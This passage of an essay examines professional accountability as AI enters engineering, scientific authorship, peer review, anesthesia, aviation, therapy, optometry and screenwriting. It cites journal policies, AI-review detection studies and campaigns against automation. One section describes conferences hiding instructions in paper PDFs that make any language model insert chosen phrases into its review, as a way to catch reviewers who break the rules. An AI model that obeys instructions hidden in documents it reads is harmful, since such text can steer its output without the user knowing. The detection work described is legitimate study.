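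They can also point to a disaster north of Boston in September 2018. A gas company's crew replaced an old main, and the plans for the job overlooked the sensors that measured the pressure in it. When the sensors registered a fall in pressure, the system pumped in more gas, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted utilities. The National Transportation Safety Board urged the state to end that exemption, and legislators did so that year. States can therefore require seals on more kinds of work, though Massachusetts extended the requirement to gas pipes only after a fatal accident.

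### Why software went unlicensed

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had been working with the IEEE Computer Society to establish software engineering as a profession, but it withdrew in 2000 because the project had become tied to licensing. ACM's leaders considered licensing premature and didn't believe it would make software more reliable. There was no agreed way to test whether a programmer could write safe code, so a licence would have given the public an assurance that its holder couldn't fulfil. Critics also complained that candidates would have to sit a general engineering exam covering subjects programmers rarely use.

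NCEES introduced a software engineering exam anyway, in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. Engineers had little reason to take it, since employers didn't ask for the licence, the industrial exemption covered most of the work, and no permit office required sealed code. Most people who build AI systems therefore answer to their employers, customers and the courts, but not to a licensing board.

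NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would expand the profession's jurisdiction into a very well-paid industry, which is a reason for suspicion, but the proposal should still be judged on its merits.

The main difficulty is the one ACM raised. A structural engineer can seal a wall because she can calculate the load at which it will fail. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model, whose builders learn what it does mostly by testing it. An engineer who sealed one as safe would be certifying something she didn't know, which by the profession's own standards would be close to plan stamping. She could honestly seal a narrower claim, for instance that a named set of tests, run on the version the company is releasing, gave the stated results. If she falsified the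 results, she could lose her licence, a penalty that licensing boards can't impose on AI developers today.

Even this would need someone outside the company to refuse an unsealed system, as a building department refuses unsealed plans. Building departments already do this when AI designs a large building, since a licensed engineer has to seal the plans no matter who or what drew them. No such office exists for the AI model itself or for the software in a car. Unless a government created one, a company whose engineer declined to seal a model could release it anyway.

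## Research: authorship and peer review

Nobody licenses the people who build AI models, but many of them also publish research, where their peers can punish them. Journal editors and conference organizers can refuse or retract a paper, and in 2026 several conferences did so on a large scale because of AI. Researchers answer to one another as authors, for what their papers claim, and as reviewers, usually unpaid, for their advice on whether to publish other people's papers. AI can now do much of the work in both roles.

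### Why a program can't be an author

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few papers listed it as a co-author. One was an article in *Nurse Education in Practice* by Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT, and the publisher later issued a correction that took the second name off. Editors needed a reason to refuse such authors, and medicine already had one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to have:

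1. contributed substantially to the study's design, or to its data or their analysis;
2. drafted the paper or critically revised it;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A language model can arguably meet the first two conditions, and it will produce a sentence approving the final version if a user asks for one. It can't meet the fourth, because if a reader suspects two years later that a figure is false, the editor needs someone who can find the original data, explain the figure and face consequences if they fabricated it. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model.

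*Nature* announced in January 2023 that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author and that researchers must document any use of one. *Science* went further that month and banned AI-written text, though by November it allowed such text with disclosure. In February the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, added that a program isn't a legal person, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. Springer bases its rule, reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on the principle that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work".

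The rule settles who takes the blame, but a byline also gives credit. A researcher who puts her name on a paper that AI mostly wrote gets credit for work she didn't do, much as an engineer who stamps someone else's plans gets a fee for a design he didn't control. Journals deal with this by asking authors to disclose their use of AI, which depends on the authors' honesty. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, and ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors about AI and to keep in mind that some won't admit to using it.

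Some publications ban AI for certain kinds of material rather than only requiring disclosure. According to Journal Metrics, the JAMA Network's August 2026 update bars authors from using AI on clinical images, even to sharpen a real scan, because a small change could make a harmless finding look like disease. RheumNow, apparently describing the same update, reports that it also prohibits using AI for reference lists, opinion pieces or correspondence about peer review. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Policy* bars contributors from using AI to write copy because, it says, conversations about public policy "can only be had among humans". That reason doesn't depend on AI making errors, so it would still apply if models improved.

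The federal definition of misconduct left it unclear whether an author who never checked an AI-generated reference had done anything wrong. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, treats invented references as a breach of its ethics code whatever the author intended. For the 2026 conference, the organizers ran software that compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every paper it flagged (ICLR (2026)). The organizers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let the authors appeal. Judges who fine lawyers for invented citations rely on opposing counsel to find them, whereas these organizers checked every paper.

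### What funders allow

Funders have stricter rules for reviewers than for applicants. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because nobody can be sure where an uploaded application will end up. The National Science Foundation lets reviewers use only approved tools for anything confidential, and encourages applicants to say how they used AI.

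Since September 2025, the NIH has also refused to treat an application as the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed it. The agency said that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. It is hard to prove that AI wrote an application, but the same notice also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, a rule that can be enforced without deciding who wrote what. The cap is similar to a daily limit on the number of scans a radiologist may sign.

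### How many reviews does AI write?

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. In November 2025, Bradley Emi reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Emi's company, Pangram Labs, sells the detector he used. The detector sorts each text into one of five classes, from fully human to fully AI. As a control, he ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before reviewers had access to ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

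The control shows that the detector rarely classes human writing as AI-generated. But many reviewers write their own review and then ask AI to improve the English, and the 2022 reviews don't show how the detector treats those. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested this with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier. They had language models polish some reviews and write others from scratch. Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the reviews that AI had written from scratch, but also classed 3.1 percent of the polished ones as AI-generated. Another detector, GPTZero, did slightly worse on both, and three free detectors did much worse.

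Saha and his co-authors conclude that the 21 percent figure may be too high, but their error rates alone would lower it only to about 19 percent, even if all the other reviewers at ICLR had used AI for polishing. The bigger uncertainty is about reviewers who give a model a few points and let it write the rest. In the researchers' simulation, about 160 words of human points became a review of nearly 700 words. Whether such a review is "AI-generated" depends on how much of its judgment came from the reviewer's points.

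Pangram's software classed 24 percent of the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which uses a detector designed to judge a review by its content, puts the figure at 5 percent and classes most of the difference as reviews that AI refined. Nobody knows which is right, since the reviewers haven't said how they used AI. Both detectors classed fewer than half the reviews as purely human.

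Emi argued that reviewers had handed over their judgment to AI as well as their prose, because AI-written reviews gave higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the averages as 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones. But lenient or hurried reviewers may use AI more, and *MELD* (2026) reports almost no difference between flagged and unflagged reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

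*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's final decisions. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 percent of the time. This gap may not show that human reviewers judge papers better, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews. ICLR had also emailed its area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers, to say which reviews two separate detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The AI scores may have predicted the decisions less well because the chairs ignored them.

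ICLR's organizers used the detector's flags to decide where to look, and promised to act only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims in the review. They didn't punish anyone because of a flag alone. Reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews lose their place in the pool. This is the traditional norm, under which the work must be sound and how the reviewer produced it hardly matters.

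### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted two policies on reviewers' use of language models for 2026, after a survey found past reviewers divided on the question (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, 2025). The conservative policy barred reviewers from using language models at all. The permissive policy let them use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy if they agreed to follow it in their own reviewing.

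On the self-interest view, reviewers should welcome AI, since they had no fee to protect and it would save them time. On the whole they did, with only 16 percent preferring the ban and 34 percent preferring the permissive policy. Yet for 29 percent of papers, authors demanded reviewers who worked without AI. Researchers seem more eager to have their own papers reviewed without AI than to review other people's papers without it.

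The organizers then hid an instruction from human readers in the PDF of every paper, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would include both phrases without knowing it. A person checked every match, and the organizers put the chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 0.0001 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

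The conference caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and deleted 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and the conference rejected those 497 papers without considering them. Some of the co-authors had presumably done nothing wrong.

This method almost never flags reviewers who followed the rules, but it misses most of those who broke them. The technique was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, models sometimes ignored the instruction, and a reviewer who retyped the answer would not be caught. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed participants anonymously afterwards. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use, often because of workload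 or because they weren't sure where the line was. The deleted reviews made up about 1 percent of all the conference's reviews. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey's percentages may be off in either direction, but the gap between them and the share of deleted reviews is too large for that to explain.

Kim's team, which included several of the conference's organizers, also randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to one of the two policies. The choice of policy had almost no effect. Acceptance rates were 27.0 percent under one policy and 26.5 percent under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

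The trial shows that allowing AI didn't make reviewers more lenient, which counts against Emi's reading of the ICLR scores. It doesn't show that the ban protects nothing, because the averages would have been the same if AI had led reviewers to accept the wrong papers and reject the right ones in equal numbers. Testing for that requires papers whose flaws the researchers already know. Human reviewers don't do well on that test either. In an earlier experiment that Kim and her colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews spotted a flaw that researchers had inserted.

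### Trusting the detector

The organizers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, found the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it to get a good review from a chatbot. He withdrew his objection when he found the same thing in a second paper. ICML's error rate of 0.0001 covers only reviewers, not authors whom a reviewer might suspect in this way. Auer also said that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that peer review needs. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that he had rarely seen such strong support for anything in years of work on peer review.

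NeurIPS relied much more on a detector in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track's rules required humans to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing. Its chairs ran the detector, Pangram, on all 969 submissions. They rejected 178 and asked for proof of compliance for another 123, such as a draft saved before the authors used AI (NeurIPS (2026)). They rejected 77 of the 178 on the detector's score alone. Authors whose papers were rejected had no ordinary right of appeal.

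The chairs had tested the detector on ten passages, each edited or written by AI in a dozen ways, and it flagged none of the permitted uses. Ten passages is a small test to support 178 rejections. But the 3 percent error rate that Saha's team found applies to a single short passage, and the detector is much less likely to be wrong about most of a long paper. That reasoning fails if an author's style keeps triggering the detector, and nobody has ruled that out. According to PulseAugur, one rejected author complained on Reddit that the detector was uncalibrated.

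ICMJE and *Nature* require a human to take responsibility for a paper, whereas the NeurIPS track required a human to have written it. An author who had checked every AI-written line and was ready to defend it could still have the paper rejected. The chairs argued that reviewers can't tell such an author from one who checked nothing, and that it isn't fair to make reviewers do the work of finding out. This is a reasonable argument about reviewers' workload, but it abandons the idea that it is enough for an author to take responsibility for the paper.

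ICLR's newest rule, in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, is more promising. A reviewer who uses AI must say so and submit the assessment she wrote herself beforehand, along with her exchanges with the model. The organizers can see whether she had formed a judgment before using the model. She could cheat by asking a second chatbot to write that assessment. But the rule makes it harder for an honest, busy reviewer to drift into nominal review. Radiologists could similarly record a first opinion before they see the software's.

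### A review that nobody signed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) took the opposite approach for its 2026 conference and openly used AI to review papers. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in five stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched the literature and criticized its own draft. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It produced all its reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

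The organizers then asked authors and reviewers to rate both kinds of review, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, and their largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Respondents rated them worse for inflating minor issues, making technical errors, and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 47 percent of the reviewers and chairs who responded agreed that the AI had found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

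These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and an author who says the AI found an error may be wrong. Biswas and his colleagues also planted errors in published papers, and their system found many more of them than a language model with a simple prompt did. They don't report the comparison that matters here, with human reviewers on the same papers. Still, the AAAI arrangement avoids the problem at ICML, because nobody had to pretend that a human had written the AI's review. The humans who made the decision could give that review as much weight as they liked.

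### Papers and proofs without a human author

The norm of human checking is under most strain when AI does the research itself. In 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR. The organizers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated. The human reviewers gave one paper, which reported a negative result, an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Humans had picked the broad topic and chosen which three papers to submit. Sakana found mistakes in the citations and judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. Workshops also accept most submissions, so the bar was low.

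Reviewers who knew more were harder to satisfy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a stranger's. But the original authors had spent months on the same question, while a typical reviewer has a few hours. If it takes that much knowledge to see what is wrong with an AI's paper, ordinary peer reviewers won't often have it.

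Mathematics has a way round this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. One specialist spending a week on each manuscript would take about 15 years to read them all. A mathematician can know that a Lean proof is valid without following the argument, though she still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If the formal version assumed that some set was finite and the paper didn't, the proof could be valid and the paper still wrong. But reading a statement and its definitions takes much less time than reading a proof.

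A mathematician who signed such a paper could honestly take responsibility for the theorem's statement and for the claim that a computer had checked the proof, much as an engineer could honestly seal a narrow claim about test results. OpenAI has warned that the manuscripts without a formal proof could contain errors. The old norm applies in full to those manuscripts, so somebody has to read them. It will always apply in full in most sciences, because no program can verify that a laboratory really ran an experiment.

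### Who gains

Authors are the first to gain from AI, because hiring and promotion depend on publications. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AI isn't the only cause, but it reduces the work of writing a paper without reducing the work of reviewing one. Authors seem to gain from submitting more papers rather than from better odds for each one. According to *MELD*, acceptance rates at ICLR were about the same for the nine-tenths of papers whose abstracts looked least like AI text, and lower for the remaining tenth. Organizers have responded by making it harder to submit many papers. ICML requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and in 2027 ICLR will allow each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review. ICLR will also continue to publish the names of authors whose papers it rejects, hoping to deter people from submitting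 work they would be ashamed of.

Publishers earn money from AI in several ways. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from licensing content to AI companies in 2024, and Wiley earned about $40 million that way in its 2025 financial year. Elsevier sells an AI research assistant built on its own database. But Taylor & Francis tells reviewers to use AI only for polishing. A publisher can defend licensing papers to AI companies while restricting reviewers' use of AI, because the papers it licenses are published and the manuscripts under review are confidential. However, publishers that charge authors for each accepted paper also benefit from a surge in papers, so they have little reason to adopt a cap like the NIH's.

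The conferences have ties to AI laboratories. OpenAI, a sponsor of the AAAI conference, donated the computing for its AI reviews, and the people who built the review system also reported that participants liked the reviews. Of ICML's four programme chairs, one works at Microsoft Research and one at Google Research. Pangram also has a commercial interest, since it sells the detector whose results caused much of the alarm. These interests don't make the findings false. The ICML trial and the AAAI survey could both have embarrassed the people who ran them, and the ICML survey did.

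### Enforcement without a licence

Researchers act faster than licensing boards and punish a larger share of those they catch. Within a single review cycle, ICML removed the offending reviews of all 506 reviewers it caught, and nearly four in five of them had papers rejected. About a fifth of the American lawyers in Charlotin's database had received a professional sanction. Researchers can also change a rule within a year and test it. ICML banned AI from reviewing in 2025 and tested the ban in a randomized trial in 2026. No state bar or medical board appears to have done anything similar.

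The penalties are much lighter than in licensed professions, though. A rejected paper can go to the next conference a few months later, and no register records the reviewer's violation, whereas a suspended lawyer loses her income. So a community without licences probably enforces this norm better against careless people and worse against determined ones. Repeating the anonymous survey a year after ICML's rejections could show whether they deterred anyone. If the share who admitted breaking the ban fell by half from 22.5 percent, a licence would look less necessary. To allow a comparison, state bars and medical boards would have to ask their own members the same question anonymously.

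Conferences could find out whether human checking is worth enforcing by planting known errors in a few hundred papers, with their authors' consent, and randomly assigning the papers to human reviewers, to AI, or to both. NeurIPS is already randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without a built-in language model, so it would only have to add the errors.

Medical journals offer an easy way to test whether holding a professional licence makes people more careful, because some of their authors are licensed doctors and others are laboratory scientists without one. Software can check both groups' papers for invented references. If the doctors' papers had clearly fewer, after allowing for the type of study, that would suggest that working under a licence makes people more careful even where they are unlikely to lose it.

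## Campaigns against automating a professional role: which succeeded and which failed

ICML's organizers could bar language models from peer review by writing a rule, because they ran the reviews. A profession that wants to keep a company's product out of its work usually has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator or a legislature. Anesthesiologists, airline pilots, therapists and optometrists have tried this. Hollywood's screenwriters, who are not licensed, went on strike instead.

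### Anesthesiologists and the sedation machine

For a colonoscopy in the United States, a nurse can give the patient older sedatives under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anesthesia professional can give propofol. Propofol wears off sooner, but too much can stop a patient's breathing. Johnson & Johnson's machine, Sedasys, let the gastroenterologist's team give propofol themselves. The team entered a dose rate, and the machine pumped in the drug while measuring oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also prompted the patient with a sound or vibration and timed how quickly he squeezed a handset. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the machine paused the drug if the patient's oxygen fell to 92 percent, then resumed at a lower rate. If he stopped breathing, it shut the drug off until a clinician restarted it. The machine was partly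 autonomous because, although a doctor was in the room, it cut the dose without waiting for anyone.

An anesthesia professional cost between $600 and $2,000 per case, compared with $150 to $200 for Sedasys, as Gapinski (2016) reported in a trade magazine for surgery centres. The share of American outpatient colonoscopies involving anesthesia staff rose from 16.7 percent in 2006 to 58.1 percent in 2015, according to *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*. The paper found that this added considerable expense and barely changed the quality of the procedures.

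The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) objected to the FDA that Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation machine, had too little safety data and couldn't prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. An outside panel recommended approval in May 2009 anyway, but the FDA rejected the machine in 2010, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. European and Canadian regulators authorized it in May 2010. The FDA approved it in May 2013, but only for colonoscopies and upper-gut examinations in adults who were healthy or had mild illness, and only with an anesthesia professional on call. The ASA backed down once those limits were in place, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its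 human counterparts* (2016). Sales began in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew the product in March 2016.

Hospitals had little reason to buy Sedasys. Insurers typically paid the clinic and its gastroenterologist a bundled fee that covered drugs and supplies, and paid an anesthesia professional separately. A clinic that used Sedasys for 2,000 colonoscopies a year at $175 each would spend $350,000 a year, on top of up to $200,000 for a machine, and collect nothing extra. Insurers would save at least $1.2 million a year if anesthesia staff had otherwise attended every case. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California at first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who qualified, but the cost of the disposable parts and the longer set-up led it to keep the machine for people who were hard to sedate, according to Gapinski's interview with its head of gastroenterology.

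Other hospitals were sorry to lose Sedasys. Virginia Mason in Seattle had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and found it efficient. A doctor there said the company had told the hospital that the decision to withdraw it was purely economic. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting jobs in its device business. The year before, it had recalled the machine because unapproved disinfectants were damaging the control unit's plastic. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists the recall as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category.

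*Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives "no market demand" as the root cause of Sedasys's failure and lists the ASA's opposition under that heading. The two are connected, because every restriction on which patients could use the machine made it harder to recover its price, and having to keep an anesthesiologist on call reduced what a clinic saved by using it. In a randomized trial that *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* summarizes, 5.8 percent of Sedasys patients had adverse events, against 8.7 percent of those who got the older sedatives. The FDA still had grounds for caution, because the trial shows that the machine compared well with the sedation a nurse could already give, but not that it matched an anesthesiologist.

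Sedasys would probably have failed because of the bundled fee even if the ASA had welcomed it. The ASA's opposition may have contributed to the four-year gap between the panel's vote and approval, during which more clinics got used to having an anesthesia professional paid for by someone else.

### Pilots and the size of the crew

Most large airliners of the 1960s carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automatic systems took over those tasks, manufacturers designed jets for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted three-person crews on new models such as the Boeing 767, and early in 1981 it threatened a nationwide shutdown. President Reagan appointed a task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely and that a third crew member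 wasn't justified on safety grounds. Boeing converted the 767s it had begun building with three-person cockpits, and by the end of the decade the new version of the 747 also had a crew of two.

Manufacturers now want to go down to one pilot for part of the flight. Under a plan called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but one would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. A 14-hour flight may need three pilots so that they can rest in turn. Using two instead would save the airline a third of its pilot costs on that route. A more ambitious plan would have one pilot fly the whole way.

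The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began a research project on both ideas in 2021, with a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to find out whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. The researchers concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes their report. They thought current technology couldn't adequately deal with a pilot who falls ill, gets drowsy or makes a mistake that no colleague is there to catch, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The agency has also listed security threats among the problems to solve. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

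Air France Flight 447 shows why a sleeping colleague may be little help in an emergency. The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest when the autopilot disconnected. He was back in about a minute and a half, and the plane hit the sea less than three minutes later. A pilot who had to wake from deep sleep would probably do worse. But two other pilots were at the controls when the plane stalled, so the accident also shows that a second pilot doesn't always help. Fatal airline accidents are too rare for a trial of reasonable size to compare how often they happen with one pilot at the controls and with two. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as workload and reaction time, which makes it very hard for manufacturers to prove equal safety, as they are required to do.

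Pilots' unions campaigned hard against the single-pilot plan, and AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause partly to them. The published reasons for the pause concern safety, however, and AIN found the result unsurprising because the regulator's safety plan had already stated in January that cockpits would need to change first. The unions don't seem to think they have won for good. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the study "not a final verdict". Airbus is expected to continue its research.

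Pilots lost their campaign for a third crew member in 1981 but have kept the second pilot since 2021, partly because the existing rules were different. American regulators had allowed crews of two on large jets since the 1960s, so the union had to show that a third person was necessary. The rules now require two pilots on airliners, so manufacturers have to show that one is enough.

### Therapists and the Illinois law

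Chatbots can hold a conversation that feels much like therapy at any hour, free or for a small monthly fee, while an hour with an American therapist commonly costs more than $100 without insurance. Therapists used legislation to oppose this automation. Both chambers of the Illinois legislature unanimously passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025.

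An Illinois act now allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients for them, or detect clients' emotions (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). They can use AI for supplementary support if they give the client written notice and get consent. AI can also produce a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it, so a professional could still approve one with little scrutiny.

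The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The state also said in its announcement, reprinted in Medical Design & Development's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, that the law would protect the jobs of thousands of behavioural health providers. The state social workers' association, which had worked on the bill, called it a win for "public protection and professional integrity", according to IDFPR (2025), the department that licenses therapists and enforces the Act.

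The evidence on safety was mixed when the law passed. Lawsuits had accused chatbot companies of harming vulnerable teenagers. But in March 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomized trial of a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Among participants with depression who used it, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than in a waiting-list group. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations. The Illinois ban doesn't depend on how well a chatbot performs, so a better trial wouldn't by itself make Therabot legal there.

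Nevada restricted AI in mental health care in June 2025, and at least five states enacted such laws in 2026, most of them requiring a licensed human to provide therapy, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust*. The laws in Rhode Island and California take effect in January 2027.

There is little evidence of enforcement. IDFPR can fine violators up to $10,000, but it relies largely on complaints, and there is no clear public record of a fine. The company behind Ash, a chatbot for emotional support, reportedly blocked users in Illinois, so the law has probably deterred firms that describe their product as therapy. It does less about general chatbots, because it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. OpenAI doesn't call ChatGPT therapy, but someone in Chicago who tells it about her divorce every night is getting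 something close to the service the law reserves for therapists.

### Optometrists and the online eye test

Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly, sold a way to renew a prescription for glasses or contact lenses from home. A customer between 18 and 55 who already had a prescription stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what she could see. The test was free, and for $35 she could send the results to an eye doctor licensed in her state, who used them to decide whether to write a new prescription.

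Optometrists in South Carolina won a 2016 state law that bars lens prescriptions based solely on a measurement of refractive error (how far the eye is from focusing correctly) or produced by an automated "kiosk", a term that includes phone apps. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, writing that it would "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Legislators overrode her by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate.

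The company sued, and spent almost six years establishing that it had the right to sue. In January 2026 the South Carolina Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners* (2026). The court asked whether the law had a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the company had to disprove every conceivable one. Two expert witnesses had testified that an eye doctor who sees a patient in person can detect glaucoma, diabetes or an infection from badly fitting contact lenses. The justices acknowledged that the witnesses had also given evidence for the company, but thought there was enough to show a public health purpose.

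The Institute for Justice's *Final Brief of Appellant*, filed by the company's lawyers, gives a less flattering account. It presents one side of the case but quotes internal documents. According to the brief, the American Optometric Association drafted a model bill against online vision tests and offered it to its state affiliates. The South Carolina association's head of lobbying warned colleagues of "a huge threat to our profession" and its business side. The state association avoided mentioning Opternative to legislators, then celebrated the veto override with an email that read "Good-bye Opternative!" In its reply to the lawsuit, the association admitted that many optometrists earn most of their money by selling frames in their shops. The company also pointed out that the association's own witnesses had renewed prescriptions without a full examination.

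The optometrists had a point about safety in 2016, because the FDA hadn't cleared the test, and it warned the company about this in 2017. The FDA has since cleared the product as substantially equivalent to an ordinary eye chart, but the law stayed the same. Optometrists could have accepted the test on the condition that every customer under 40 had seen an eye doctor within a few years, which would have dealt with most of the undetected disease. Instead, they sought a rule that protected the shop visit. Of the four campaigns, this is the strongest evidence for the self-interest view, because the profession rejected a tool that already had a licensed doctor's sign-off.

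The ban has limited reach, since the company offers the test in 35 states and the court noted that South Carolina doctors may still use it alongside an in-person exam. Without the ban, the state's optometrists would presumably have faced the same competition as optometrists elsewhere.

### The writers' contracts

Screenwriters don't need a licence, and no law stops a studio from filming a script that a chatbot wrote. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September. AI was one of the main issues, and the studios had at first rejected the union's proposals on it.

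The resulting contract doesn't ban AI scripts, but its central rule is that AI isn't a writer, as the union's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A studio can't hand someone an unpublished AI draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. Studios must disclose any AI material they give to writers and can't require them to use AI. Writers may use it if the company agrees.

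These terms protect pay and credit more than human judgment. A writer who lightly edits a chatbot's draft gets an author's fee and credit, which *Nature* and the ICMJE have tried to prevent in science. The writers' position makes sense for a union, which defends its members' earnings and doesn't need to claim that it protects the audience.

The next contract took about three weeks to negotiate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). It runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. It also requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The union's summary does not mention a right to refuse a licence or to receive a share of the money.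 The negotiators concentrated on a health fund that was short of money, partly because there were fewer jobs. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that just over 90 percent of voters approved the deal, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023.

A contract is also a weaker barrier than a licensing law because it binds only the companies that sign it. A new studio with no union agreement could make a series without hiring any writers, but Illinois law applies to therapy companies whether or not they agree to it.

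### What explains the results

The table sets the five explanations people usually offer against the campaigns, with the pilots' two disputes in separate rows.

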